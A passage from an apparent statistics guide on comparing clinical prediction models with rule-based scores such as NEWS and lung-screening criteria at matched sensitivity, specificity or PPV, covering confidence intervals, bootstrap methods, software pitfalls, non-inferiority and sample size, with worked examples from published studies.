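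The third option is to interpolate, drawing a straight line between two neighbouring points and reading off the value at the target. This is equivalent to flagging some borderline patients at random. At the invented hospital, lowering the threshold from the 80% point to the 90% point flags 1,190 more patients, 50 of whom have the condition. To flag exactly 3,250 patients, the hospital would flag the 2,110 above the higher threshold and pick 1,140 of the 1,190 at random. On average, 48 of those 1,140 would have the condition, bringing the total to the 448 cases in the table.

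González-Pérez, Stensrud and Piccininni (2026), in *On the Choice of Using Raw or Demographically-Corrected Scores*, set this out formally for memory and thinking tests scored in whole points. In the notation used earlier, with Y for the score and D for the condition, let a be the target false-positive rate and c the score at which the rate would first reach or pass it. Everyone above c gets a flag, and a patient exactly at c gets one with probability

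r = (a − Pr(Y > c | D = 0)) ÷ Pr(Y = c | D = 0)

The sensitivity at the target is then Pr(Y > c | D = 1) + r × Pr(Y = c | D = 1), which lies on the straight line between the two neighbouring points. González-Pérez and colleagues use the random rule only to compare scores at the same false-positive rate, and note that clinics apply these tests with a hard cut-off. Few hospitals would want to treat two patients with the same score differently at random. They could break ties with other information, such as age, but that would create a new score that would need to be tested separately.

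Interpolation usually puts the coarser system at a slight disadvantage. A good system's curve bends above the straight line between two points, so the line understates its sensitivity. The error grows with the gap between the points, and the coarser system has wider gaps.

### Rules with two cut-offs and curves that cross

Some rules have two cut-offs that call for different responses, as NEWS does at 5 and 7. Researchers should treat these as two rules and go through the five steps for each, which gives the model two thresholds. They should also report the two gains separately, since a model may do well at one level of risk and poorly at the other.

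Fixing the same measure, either sensitivity or specificity, at both of the rule's cut-offs keeps the model's thresholds in order. A strong model's thresholds can end up reversed if sensitivity is fixed at the lower cut-off, where the aim is to miss few patients, and specificity at the upper one, where each alarm calls out an expensive team. Suppose a rule's lower cut-off, for urgent review, finds 80% of cases, and its upper cut-off, for emergencies, has a false-positive rate of 20%. If a model finds 80% of cases at a false-positive rate of only 18%, its emergency threshold would be lower than its urgent review threshold, and it would call the emergency team to more patients than it sent for review.

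*A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (Joshi, Wood and colleagues, 2026) compares two alert levels of a model from a hospital in Wigan, England, with a single NEWS2 cut-off. The researchers lined up PPV and sensitivity on validation data and took a model score of 20 as the equivalent of a NEWS2 of 7. They then set stricter thresholds for use on the wards, 50 for an amber alert and 80 for a red one, and tested the model on patients admitted later. At the red threshold, PPV was 60%, compared with 16% for NEWS2.

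Joshi and colleagues set the thresholds on earlier patients, which was good practice, but their headline figure comes from a threshold far above the one matched to NEWS2. They describe sensitivity as comparable to NEWS2, but raising a threshold from 20 to 80 can lower sensitivity and cannot raise it. Readers therefore need the sensitivity beside each PPV to judge how much of the improvement comes from being more selective. At a score of 20, where the two systems had similar PPV and sensitivity, the validation data showed little gain.

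For a rule with a single cut-off, matching on sensitivity and matching on specificity can't lead to opposite conclusions about which system is better. If the model finds more cases than the rule at the same false-positive rate, its threshold can be raised until it finds the same number, with no more false alarms. The conclusions can differ when the rule has several cut-offs and its curve crosses the model's, because the model is then better at some cut-offs and worse at others. This happens in a simulation of diabetic ketoacidosis discussed later.

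Halpern and colleagues give an example from scans for hidden infection at two hospitals. At a false-positive rate of 10%, sensitivity was 57% at one hospital and 36% at the other. The gap shrank to 7 percentage points at a false-positive rate of 50% and disappeared at 80%. At 90%, sensitivity was one point higher at the second hospital. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the data don't establish that the true ROC curves cross, but they show how much a comparison at a single matched rate can depend on the rate researchers choose. A hospital that might change its cut-off should match the model to the rule at every cut-off it would seriously consider.

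### Reading an unmatched study: thyroid eye disease

Readers can often work out a matched comparison from a paper that doesn't report one. *Validation and Development of Claims-Based Algorithms for Identifying Thyroid Eye Disease* (Ma, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six rules and a model for finding people with this autoimmune eye condition in US insurance claims. The purpose was to identify cases for research, not to guide patient care, but the statistical problem is the same. The best rule required a claim for an overactive thyroid and another for an eye sign such as bulging eyes or double vision.

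| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Best rule | 33.4% | 86.8% |
| Model, threshold 0.75 | 49.0% | 78.4% |
| Model, threshold 0.80 | 40.1% | 85.4% |
| Model, threshold 0.85 | 27.7% | 92.5% |

None of the thresholds matches the rule. At 0.75 the model finds many more cases than the rule but has a lower specificity, and at 0.85 it finds fewer cases but has a higher specificity. Ma and colleagues discuss mainly these two thresholds and don't calculate a matched result. A straight line between the two points gives a sensitivity of about 36% at the rule's specificity, a gain of 3 percentage points over the rule. Replacing 0.75 with the closer threshold of 0.80 raises the estimate to nearly 38%, a gain of about 4 points. The second estimate is better because the line spans a smaller gap in the curve.

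Which metric is matched matters a lot here, because 72% of the people in the study had the disease. By the same method, when the model matches the rule's sensitivity, its specificity is about 89%, 2 points higher than the rule's. When it matches the rule's PPV, its sensitivity is about 43%, 10 points higher than the rule's, but its false-positive rate is 17%, compared with 13% for the rule.

The model and the rules also don't seem to have been tested on the same patients. Ma and colleagues trained the model on a random half of the 92,150 people and tested it on the other half. The model's confidence intervals fit a group of that size, but the rules' are narrower, which suggests the rules were tested on everyone. Because the split was random, the rule's sensitivity on the test half was probably within half a percentage point of 33.4%, so the difference in patients adds a little noise without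 clearly favouring either side.

The labels are a bigger concern because they came from software that reads doctors' notes and had a reported false-positive rate of 23%. The model was trained on the same labels and may have learned some of the software's mistakes, which would count in the model's favour. This could matter because the gain is only about 4 points.

The model looks much stronger against the broadest of the six rules, which accepted any of a long list of eye symptoms. That rule had a sensitivity of 48.7% and a specificity of 59.9%. At a threshold of 0.75, the model had almost the same sensitivity and a specificity 18 points higher. Ma and colleagues highlight a similar comparison in their abstract, using a simplified version of the model. It is properly matched, but against a weak rule. They call the overall improvement modest, which fits the comparison with the best rule.

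### Matching on the number selected: lung screening

*Selection criteria for lung-cancer screening* (Tammemägi, Katki and colleagues, 2013) tested whether a model could choose people for screening better than the entry criteria of a large American trial. Those criteria included having smoked at least 30 pack-years (the equivalent of a pack a day for 30 years) and, for former smokers, having quit less than 15 years earlier. The model, PLCOm2012, estimated each person's risk of being diagnosed with lung cancer within six years.

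Of 37,332 current and former smokers in the validation group, 14,144 met the trial's criteria. Tammemägi and colleagues therefore selected the 14,144 people with the highest risk according to the model.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial criteria | 71.1% | 62.7% | 3.4% |
| PLCOm2012 | 83.0% | 62.9% | 4.0% |

The model would have missed 41% fewer cancers with the same number of scans. That works out to selecting about 80 more people with cancer and 80 fewer without. Because more than 36,000 people did not get cancer, this barely changed specificity, so the study is nearly a matched-specificity comparison as well. The researchers set the threshold by ranking the same people they used to measure the result, so it is descriptive in the sense explained above, though with a group this large, choosing it on a separate, similar group would not have moved it far.

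Later work has supported the finding, though the size of the gain has varied. *Risk prediction models for selection of lung cancer screening candidates* tested several risk models on people from the same research programme, at thresholds that selected about as many people as the trial criteria. All the models had higher sensitivity and specificity than the criteria. *Next‐generation proteomics improves lung cancer risk prediction* compared PLCOm2012 with several sets of screening criteria, with the same number of people selected in each comparison. In its validation group, the criteria would have selected between 59% and 73% of the people who developed cancer and PLCOm2012 between 65% and 77%, a smaller lead than the 12 points in 2013.

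The German HANSE study fixed the model's risk threshold before recruiting anyone. Vogel-Claussen, Bollmann and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of NELSON versus PLCOm2012 lung cancer screening eligibility criteria in Germany*, compared the PLCOm2012 model with the age and smoking criteria of NELSON, a European screening trial. They chose a threshold of 1.58% because they expected it to select as many people as the NELSON criteria. The model actually selected 4,167 people and the criteria 3,916. Screening found cancer in 108 of the people selected by the model (2.59%) and 85 of those selected by the criteria (2.17%).

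The model's group had 251 more people, but at the NELSON group's cancer rate, they would account for only about 5 of the 23 extra cancers. The two groups overlapped heavily, and the people who qualified under only one system are the most informative. The published totals imply that 1,275 people qualified only under the model, including 26 with cancer, and 1,024 qualified only under NELSON, including 3 with cancer. The study scanned only people who met at least one set of criteria, so its data can't be used to estimate either system's sensitivity among all smokers.

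Health services could benefit from these comparisons without adopting a matched threshold. *Evaluation of the Lung Cancer Risks at Which to Screen* derived one threshold for PLCOm2012 by matching the proportion of smokers selected by US criteria. It set another at 1.51%, the risk above which people screened with CT consistently had lower lung cancer death rates than people screened with chest X-rays. British programmes use the 1.51% threshold. *Pilot feasibility study to deliver low-dose CT lung cancer screening in Scotland* applied it in line with the protocol for England, alongside a second risk model. In the United States, eligibility still depends on age and smoking criteria. IARC's *Performance of lung cancer risk prediction models* (2026) reports that every risk-based strategy in a comparison of 16 models was more efficient on average than those criteria, and that they also reduced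 racial and ethnic differences in efficiency.

### Matching on PPV: the HAVEN ward score

In *Detecting Deteriorating Patients in the Hospital* (2021), Pimentel, Redfern and colleagues matched on PPV. Their model, HAVEN, combines vital signs with blood tests, earlier diagnoses and frailty to predict a cardiac arrest or an unplanned move to intensive care. They trained it on 230,415 admissions to one British hospital and tested it on 266,295 admissions to four, including later admissions to the first.

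At a PPV of 10%, HAVEN identified 42% of these events up to 48 hours ahead. The next best score, LAPS-2, which uses laboratory results, identified 22%, and NEWS did about as well. Results were counted by admission.

A PPV of 10% means nine false alarms for every event found. For every 100 events, HAVEN would find 42 with 378 false alarms, and LAPS-2 would find 22 with 198. HAVEN finds nearly twice as many events but also raises nearly twice as many false alarms. That may be worthwhile if staff have time to see ten patients for each one in danger. A hospital with no spare staff time would need to know how many events HAVEN finds with the same number of flags as NEWS, and HAVEN's advantage would be smaller by that measure. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that the workload would be significant. They also point out that LAPS-2 was built to predict deaths, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

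The thresholds appear to come from the test data, so the PPV of 10% is exact for those admissions and would differ in a hospital where events are more or less common.

HAVEN has had less practical influence than PLCOm2012. Pimentel and colleagues planned to validate it in more hospitals before measuring its effect on patients, but no trial of that effect seems to have appeared. *Dynamic early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration* suggests that the model's complexity could make it harder for clinicians to interpret and harder to adopt widely.

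## Testing the matched difference

At a sensitivity of 80%, the hypothetical model has a specificity of 82% and the rule has a specificity of 70%. This 12-point gain was measured in one group of 10,000 patients, and another group from the same hospital would give a slightly different figure. Researchers therefore report a confidence interval, the range of true gains that fit the data reasonably well. How wide the interval should be depends mostly on where the model's threshold came from.

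### Patients on whom the two systems disagree

Both systems assess the same patients, so the data are paired. Calling patients with the condition cases and the rest non-cases, the results at matched sensitivity are:

| | Cases (500) | Non-cases (9,500) |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 340 | 1,200 |
| Only the rule flags | 60 | 1,650 |
| Only the model flags | 60 | 510 |
| Neither flags | 40 | 6,140 |

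The whole gain in specificity comes from the 2,160 non-cases on whom the systems disagree: (1,650 − 510) ÷ 9,500 = 12%. McNemar's test uses only these patients. If the two specificities were really equal, each disagreement would be as likely to go one way as the other, and each count would be near 1,080. Writing b and c for the two counts, the test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. Here the statistic is 1,140² ÷ 2,160, or about 602, so chance is not a believable explanation for the difference. The formula is unreliable when there are few disagreements, so researchers then calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (2026) uses the exact version for fewer than 25 disagreements.

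The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the estimate, comes from the same counts. With n for the number of non-cases, it is

√(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

This gives a standard error of 0.47 percentage points and a 95% interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) of 11.1 to 12.9 points. Treating the systems as if they had assessed separate groups of patients would raise the standard error to 0.61 points. For small samples, Roldán-Nofuentes (2020), in *Compbdt*, uses a version of this interval that adds one patient to each disagreement count.

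Roldán-Nofuentes applies these methods to two yes-or-no tests for coronary artery disease, an exercise test and a history of chest pain. All 871 patients also had angiography, the definitive test. The two tests had specificities of 74.1% and 74.9%, so the comparison is nearly matched without any tuning. Among the 608 patients with the disease, 81 were positive only on chest pain history and 29 only on the exercise test. Chest pain history was 8.6 percentage points more sensitive, with an interval of 5.2 to 11.9.

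McNemar's test is valid without adjustment when researchers fixed the model's threshold on other data, because the model is then just another yes-or-no test. A significant result shows that the model at that threshold is more specific than the rule, but not that the two are equally sensitive. Among the invented cases, the model and the rule each catch 60 that the other misses, so the measured difference in sensitivity is zero, with a standard error of √120 ÷ 500, or 2.2 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from 4.3 points worse than the rule to 4.3 points better, which is about 21 cases in either direction. A paper that uses a fixed threshold should report intervals for the differences in both sensitivity and specificity.

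### When the same patients set the threshold

If the researchers had instead chosen the threshold on the 10,000 test patients, the match would be exact, but the uncertainty about sensitivity would now affect the specificity. If the sample happened to include some cases with unusually low model scores, the researchers would have to lower the threshold to reach 80% sensitivity, which would flag more non-cases.

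The delta method gives the size of this effect. It estimates how an error in one quantity carries over to another by treating the curve that connects them as a straight line over a short distance. Let S and F be the sensitivity and false-positive rate measured in the sample, with subscripts R for the rule and M for the model. The model's values are measured at the threshold that would match the rule exactly in an unlimited number of patients.

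In the sample, the model's sensitivity at that ideal threshold differs from the rule's by S_R − S_M, purely by chance. The researchers move the threshold to close this gap. If the ROC curve has slope s at that point, meaning that sensitivity rises by s points for each point of false-positive rate, closing the gap raises the model's false-positive rate by (S_R − S_M) ÷ s. The measured gain in specificity is therefore approximately

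gain = (F_R − F_M) − (S_R − S_M) ÷ s

The false-positive rates depend only on the non-cases and the sensitivities only on the cases. Because these are different patients, the errors are independent and their variances (squared standard errors) add up:

Var(gain) = Var(F_R − F_M) + Var(S_R − S_M) ÷ s²

On the invented model's curve, sensitivity rises from 70% to 90% as the false-positive rate rises from 12% to 30%, a slope of about 1.1. The non-cases contribute the earlier standard error of 0.47 points, and the cases contribute 2.19 ÷ 1.1, or about 2.0 points. The combined standard error is √(0.47² + 2.0²), or about 2.05 points, so the interval is roughly 8 to 16 points instead of 11 to 13. The model is still clearly better, but the interval is more than four times as wide, and about 95% of the variance comes from the 500 cases.

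The slope is difficult to estimate. Just to the left of the matched point, the invented curve has a slope of 1.67, which would give an interval of 9.3 to 14.7. Just to the right, the slope is 0.83, which would give an interval of 6.8 to 17.2. *Comparison of the likelihood ratios of two diagnostic tests* (2024) explains that the slope between two thresholds is the likelihood ratio for scores in that range, or how many times more common those scores are among cases than among non-cases. The slope over a short stretch of the curve is noisy because the stretch contains few cases, but a long stretch may bend, so its overall slope may differ from the slope at the matched point. *Design-based causal inference for ROC curves* (2026) estimates the slope directly from the observed curve, over a window that narrows as the sample grows.

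If the paper claims a gain "at equal sensitivity", taking the threshold from separate validation data does not remove this uncertainty. With 500 validation cases and similar disagreements, the frozen threshold could easily be a couple of points of sensitivity away from a true match. The interval for that claim still needs to include the contribution from cases, calculated from the validation group. The narrow interval of 11 to 13 points applies only to the difference in specificity at the hospital's frozen threshold.

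All these intervals also treat the trained model as fixed, which is reasonable on separate test data but not on the patients used to train it. *Inference for ROC Curves Based on Estimated Predictive Indices* (2021) deals with the extra error from estimating a model's coefficients and its ROC curve on the same sample.

### Why matching on specificity adds less error

When researchers match on specificity, the non-cases set the threshold and the gain is in sensitivity. The same reasoning gives

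Var(gain) = Var(S_M − S_R) + s² × Var(F_M − F_R)

At the rule's specificity of 70%, the invented model finds 450 cases and the rule finds 400, a gain of 10 percentage points in sensitivity. Lowering the model's threshold from the matched-sensitivity point adds flags and removes none, so both systems still flag at least 1,200 of the same non-cases. Their results therefore differ on at most 3,300 non-cases, and the standard error of the difference in false-positive rates is at most 0.6 points. The model's ROC curve has a slope of at most 0.83 here, so matching contributes at most 0.5 points to the standard error of the sensitivity gain.

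The cases contribute between 1.6 and 2.4 points, depending on which cases the lower threshold picks up. Including the 0.5 points from matching raises the total by less than 0.1. A paper that matches on specificity with thousands of non-cases can treat the threshold as known without much harm. Doing the same at matched sensitivity would make the interval in the invented example far too narrow.

The formula for a single test comes from work by Linnet in 1987, and Zhou and Qin (2003) set it out in general form in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Sensitivity at a Fixed Level of Specificity*. They explain that a 95% confidence interval can contain the true sensitivity much less than 95% of the time if it ignores the error in the threshold. But Linnet's correction requires estimates of how densely scores are packed around the threshold, and these can be poor in small samples.

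### Methods for a rule and for two curves

Statisticians have studied how to compare a rule with a model since at least 1991, when Beam and Wieand's *A Statistical Method for the Comparison of a Discrete Diagnostic Test* addressed how to compare one discrete test with several continuous ones. Most later methods compare two continuous scores at a level chosen in advance, such as a sensitivity of 80%.

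A rule's sensitivity is an estimate. The invented rule found 400 of 500 cases, but its true sensitivity might be 78% or 82%. If researchers treated 80% as an exact target, they would count only the model's error of 1.8 points instead of the paired error of 2.2, and the interval for the gain would be too narrow, at 8.7 to 15.3 points. If the two systems disagreed on fewer than 80 of the 500 cases, the same shortcut would make the interval too wide, because it ignores the correlation between the two systems' errors.

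Bantis and Feng (2016), in *Comparison of two correlated ROC curves at a given specificity or sensitivity*, offer several methods for comparing two continuous scores. Some assume that the scores follow a normal distribution, either directly or after a transformation, while others smooth the observed distribution without assuming a shape. These methods suit a comparison between two models. They suit NEWS less well because its totals are whole numbers with many ties, and they don't apply to a yes-or-no rule.

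Newer work concentrates on confidence intervals. Huang, Parakati and colleagues (2023), in *Interval estimation for operating characteristic of continuous biomarkers*, point out that the usual interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, can behave erratically for proportions even when the threshold is known. They adapt the score interval, which contains every possible true value that is compatible with the data when the standard error is calculated from that value. *A better confidence interval for the sensitivity* (2017) proposes two more intervals for sensitivity at a fixed specificity.

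In a small study, the choice of method can change the interval a great deal. Parakati (2017), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for Sensitivity Under Controlled Specificity in Medical Tests*, applied two new methods to the ovarian gene measurement described earlier, which covered 53 tissue samples. At a specificity of 80%, one method gave an interval for sensitivity of 31% to 83%, and the other gave 9% to 87%. With hundreds of cases, the methods should differ much less, and choosing between them matters less than using one that allows for the matching.

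### Repeating the match in a bootstrap

The bootstrap avoids estimating the slope. It treats the study's patients as a stand-in for the whole population and draws many new samples from them. For a match made on the test data, the steps are:

1. Draw 10,000 patients at random from the original 10,000, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Keep each patient's outcome, rule result and model score together.
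2. Calculate the rule's sensitivity in the new sample.
3. Reset the model's threshold to match it.
4. Record the difference in specificity.
5. Repeat at least 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

The third step is easy to leave out. A program that keeps the original threshold in every sample treats it as known in advance, and will return an interval of about 11 to 13 points. If the threshold was set on other data and the claim concerns only that threshold, the program should keep it fixed.

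Matching two tests on their false-positive rate can add considerable uncertainty to their estimated sensitivities, because the thresholds must be estimated too. *Estimation and Comparison of Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves* (Pepe, Longton and Janes, 2008) compares two blood markers for pancreatic cancer in 141 people, 90 of whom had the disease. At a false-positive rate of 20%, sensitivity was 78% for CA 19-9 and 49% for CA 125. The standard error for CA 125 would be about 5 points if its threshold were treated as known, but the bootstrap gave 13, because the threshold was estimated from only 51 people without cancer. The interval for the 29-point difference between the markers ran from 4 to 58 points.

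Bootstrap intervals can fail in small samples too. In a simulation by Zhou and Qin with 20 cases and 20 non-cases, 95% intervals of a widely used type called BCa contained the true sensitivity only 71% of the time. In a study of 21 melanomas and 51 harmless moles, a skin examination had an estimated sensitivity of 71% at 90% specificity, but the BCa interval was 100% to 100%. Zhou and Qin's method, which adds two detected and two missed cases to each sample before calculating sensitivity, gave an interval of 29% to 93%.

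Qin, Hsu and Zhou (2005), in *New Confidence Intervals for the Difference between Two Sensitivities*, compared intervals for two tests on the same patients. A modified BCa bootstrap interval, which adds one detected and one missed case, usually had more accurate coverage than an older formula based on estimated slopes, whose intervals were sometimes twice as long. No single bootstrap interval is best for every comparison, so a study with few cases should name the one it used.

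The samples must consist of patients, not observations. A patient with 30 sets of vital signs provides much less information than 30 patients with one set each, since a rule that wrongly flags the patient's first set will probably flag many of the others. McNemar's test and the delta-method formula both treat all 30 sets as independent. The delta-method formula also assumes that cases and non-cases are different people, which is false when one patient contributes normal readings on Monday and readings that precede a deterioration on Thursday.

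*Fallopian Tube Cytology for Exploratory Detection of Adnexal Malignancy* handles this by drawing patients at random and keeping all of each patient's observations. *C-Reactive Protein-to-Albumin Ratio and Hospital-Recorded Mortality* had the same problem with repeated hospital stays. It also sampled by patient, and it repeated the comparison using only each patient's first stay. Using only first stays is simple and works with any test, but it discards data and may change the mix of patients.

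The resampling should also match how the study recruited people. Pepe and colleagues draw cases and non-cases separately if the researchers fixed the number of each, and draw from everyone together otherwise. In a hospital cohort, this choice has little effect on sensitivity and specificity, but it matters more when matching on PPV or the number flagged, because both depend on prevalence. Drawing cases and non-cases separately would hold prevalence constant and leave out the uncertainty it contributes.

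### What the software does

For a frozen threshold, compbdt and DTComPair, two programs written in the statistical language R, need little more than the disagreement table. Roldán-Nofuentes's compbdt takes eight counts, which for the invented example are 340, 60, 60, 40, 1,200, 1,650, 510 and 6,140. It prints an interval for a difference only if the difference is statistically significant, so here it would give one for specificity but not for sensitivity. The hospital needs the sensitivity interval to know how many cases it might lose, and can calculate it from the formula given earlier.

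Software for ROC curves, including the widely used R package pROC, is designed for two scores with many possible values. Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011) describe in *pROC* a bootstrap test that compares both curves at one chosen sensitivity or specificity in every sample. According to pROC's help page *Compare two ROC curves*, the "sensitivity" option fixes sensitivity and compares specificities, although an introductory sentence on the same page describes the options the other way round.

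A yes-or-no rule is a problem for this test because its sensitivity varies from one bootstrap sample to the next while the target stays at 80%. The program therefore has to read the rule's specificity from the straight lines that join its single point to the corners of the plot. Suppose the invented rule's specificity is 70% in two samples, but its sensitivity is 82% in the first and 78% in the second. At 80% sensitivity, the program would read its specificity as 70.7% in the first sample and 63.6% in the second. The rule can't operate at either of those points, and the jumps between them distort the standard error.

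The problem could be worse in SenSpe, an R package that implements the methods of Huang and colleagues. Its manual, Huang (2024), *Estimating Specificity at Controlled Sensitivity, or Vice Versa*, defines the threshold as the one with the lowest observed sensitivity that reaches the target. If the target were 80% and a rule found 79% of cases in a bootstrap sample, the only way to reach the target would be to flag everyone, which would reduce specificity to zero. SenSpe is useful for comparing two models or evaluating one model at a fixed target, but not for a rule with a single cut-off.

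The Stata command comproc, by Pepe and colleagues, can resample whole patients, which the pROC test cannot. Like the pROC test, though, it compares curves at a fixed level, so it does not account for changes in a rule's sensitivity from sample to sample. The safest approach is to write the five bootstrap steps as a short program. Robin and colleagues found that 2,000 bootstrap samples give a stable value for only the first significant digit of an interval's limits, and that the second digit requires about 10,000.

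### Showing that the model is not worse

A hospital may want evidence that the model is no worse than the rule, for instance because the model runs automatically and saves nurses' time. A non-significant test doesn't provide that evidence. Qin and colleagues compared skin examination with and without a magnifying instrument in 21 patients with melanoma and 51 without it. Every interval for the difference in sensitivity included zero, and they concluded that the instrument gave no significant advantage. With so few melanomas, the study could easily have missed a large advantage.

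A non-inferiority test requires the hospital to decide in advance how much worse the model could be and still be acceptable. The model passes if the whole 95% interval lies on the acceptable side of this margin. If the invented hospital would tolerate a loss of 5 percentage points of sensitivity, or 25 of its 500 cases, the frozen model passes, because the largest loss in the interval is 4.3 points. With a margin of 3 points, or 15 cases, the model fails, even though both systems found 400 cases.

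The hospital can also set the margin on the matched difference. At matched sensitivity, a margin of 3 points of specificity would allow up to 285 extra false alarms among the 9,500 non-cases. The standard error of this difference has to include the matching error. If it is 2 points, a model with the same measured specificity as the rule would have an interval of about −4 to 4 points and would fail, because the interval extends below −3.

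Researchers sometimes set the margin on AUROC instead. *Comparative evaluation of multimarker algorithms for early-stage HCC detection*, which compares blood-test algorithms for liver cancer, uses a margin of 0.01 and a bootstrap test. AUROC covers every threshold, so a margin on it doesn't limit the loss in sensitivity or specificity at the threshold a clinic would use. The same bootstrap test also works at matched sensitivity or specificity.

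### How many cases the study needs

The delta-method formula also gives the sample size. In the invented example, the systems disagree on 24% of cases and about 23% of non-cases. If those proportions, the slope and the 5% prevalence stay the same, the matched gain has these standard errors when the match uses the test data:

| Cases | Patients | Standard error | 95% interval for a 12-point gain |
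|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,000 | 4.6 points | 3 to 21 |
| 500 | 10,000 | 2.0 points | 8 to 16 |
| 2,000 | 40,000 | 1.0 point | 10 to 14 |

A study needs about 115 cases for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 12 points, and about 660 for a gain of 5 points. Extra non-cases help little at matched sensitivity. Another 9,500 in the invented study would barely change the standard error, but another 500 cases would cut it from 2.0 to 1.5 points. A hospital studying a rare condition may therefore do better to extend the study back several years than to add wards where the condition hardly ever occurs.

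If the two systems are truly equally sensitive and disagree on 24% of cases, a non-inferiority test needs about 750 cases for an 80% chance of passing with a 5-point margin, and about 2,100 with a 3-point margin. The required number of cases is proportional to the rate of disagreement, so a model that makes nearly the same decisions as the rule can be tested with fewer. Researchers who don't know this rate in advance can use its upper limit, which is 40% for two systems that each miss 20% of cases.

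### Testing several matches at once

A study might match the model to NEWS at the trigger scores of 5 and 7, on both sensitivity and specificity, which gives four tests. Each test has a 5% chance of a false positive if the model is no better than NEWS, so the chance of at least one is higher than 5%. Robin and colleagues warn that pROC does not correct for this.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. Holm's method, which Roldán-Nofuentes uses, gives the same protection against false positives and rejects at least as many false null hypotheses. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. If three matches give p-values of 0.004, 0.02 and 0.04, only the first is significant under Bonferroni, because the limit is 0.0167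 for all of them. Holm's limits are 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so all three are significant.

No correction for multiple testing is necessary when the model has to pass every test. A hospital that will adopt the model only if it is more specific than the rule and also non-inferior in sensitivity can run both tests at the usual significance level, because passing one of them by chance is not enough. For a rule with one cut-off, researchers can use the match they chose in advance as the only formal test and report any others as descriptive.

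## A hospital comparison worked through: NEWS and five other scores

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared how well three rules and three models predicted deterioration in ward patients. It covered 362,926 stays between March 2019 and November 2023 at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven Health System, in the north-eastern United States. Deterioration was defined as a move from the ward to intensive care or a death on the ward, and it happened in 16,693 stays, or 4.6%.

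### The six scores and the two matches

The rules were NEWS, NEWS2 and MEWS. The models were all commercial products:

- eCART, in its fifth version, uses 97 inputs, including vital signs, blood tests, nurses' records and recent trends. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, describe how they built it from a long series of small decision trees, using 901,491 admissions in Illinois.
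- The Epic Deterioration Index (EDI) comes with the record system that many US hospitals buy from the company Epic. It updates every 15 minutes, and *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* notes that Epic has not published its structure or how it was trained.
- The Rothman Index is an older composite score. It falls as patients get sicker, so it flags a patient at or below its threshold.

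The scores update at different times, so the researchers matched each EDI value with the latest value of every other score. They then picked one moment at random from each stay, so that long stays wouldn't dominate the results, and repeated this 100 times. A flag counted as correct if the patient deteriorated within the next 24 hours.

For each score, Edelson and colleagues chose the threshold with the sensitivity closest to that of NEWS at its urgent trigger of 5, and another with the specificity closest to that of NEWS at its emergency trigger of 7. Matching sensitivity at one trigger and specificity at the other can place a strong model's urgent threshold above its emergency threshold, but that did not happen here. They chose and tested the thresholds on the same hospital stays, which matters little with so many events.

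A team at the University of Minnesota had earlier proposed fixed targets instead: a sensitivity of at least 50% for the lower threshold and a PPV of at least 10% for the upper one. Edelson and colleagues object that NEWS itself might fail an arbitrary target. NEWS missed both targets in Churpek and colleagues' larger group of 1.8 million admissions, with a sensitivity of 49.7% at a trigger of 5 and a PPV of 9.9% at 7.

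### Results by observation

These are the results at the sensitivity of NEWS 5:

| Score and threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS, 5 | 51.5% | 94.5% | 9.5% |
| eCART, 94 | 52.2% | 97.2% | 17.3% |
| NEWS2, 6 | 50.1% | 94.2% | 8.7% |
| Rothman Index, 41 | 51.2% | 92.3% | 6.9% |
| EDI, 41 | 50.7% | 91.5% | 6.3% |
| MEWS, 3 | 43.7% | 94.6% | 8.2% |

eCART's gain of 2.7 points in specificity sounds small, but it cuts the false-positive rate from 5.5% to 2.8%. In 10,000 observations, each system would raise about 57 correct flags, along with 543 false ones for NEWS and 273 for eCART. eCART's sensitivity was also slightly higher than that of NEWS, so the gain did not come from missing more events.

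At this matched sensitivity, the Rothman Index had a false-positive rate of 7.7%, which means about 40% more false alarms than NEWS. A hospital comparing only AUROCs would have missed this difference, because the two were almost identical (0.828 and 0.829).

MEWS has too few distinct values to match the target sensitivity closely. A threshold of 3 gave a sensitivity almost 8 points below the target, and the next threshold down must have overshot it by more. As Edelson and colleagues point out, the PPV of 8.2% for MEWS is higher than those of the Rothman Index and the EDI partly because MEWS was more selective at its threshold. Linear interpolation between the Rothman Index's two published thresholds gives a PPV of about 7.9% at the sensitivity of MEWS, which removes most of the difference. MEWS at a threshold of 3 has nearly the same specificity as NEWS at a threshold of 5, so those two can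 be compared directly, and NEWS has the higher sensitivity.

At the specificity of NEWS 7, eCART's sensitivity was 42.5%, against 31.5% for NEWS. The other four scores had lower sensitivities than NEWS, from 24.2% for the EDI to 30.5% for NEWS2.

British hospitals can't simply copy these thresholds because they use NEWS2, which is still the version in Primary Care Notebook's summary of sepsis guidance updated in September 2026. At Yale, NEWS2 needed a trigger of 6 to come close to the sensitivity of NEWS at 5. A NEWS2 trigger of 5 would be more sensitive, so eCART would probably need a threshold below 94 to match it.

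### Results by stay

Edelson and colleagues then applied the same thresholds to whole hospital stays. They counted a deterioration as caught if the score had reached its threshold at any earlier time on the ward, even several days before.

| Score and threshold | Stays with an alert | Deteriorations caught | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS, 5 | 115,301 (31.8%) | 14,055 (84.2%) | 31 hours |
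| eCART, 94 | 73,761 (20.3%) | 13,989 (83.8%) | 22 hours |
| Rothman Index, 41 | 76,287 (21.0%) | 11,805 (70.7%) | 20 hours |
| EDI, 41 | 121,471 (33.5%) | 13,685 (82.0%) | 31 hours |
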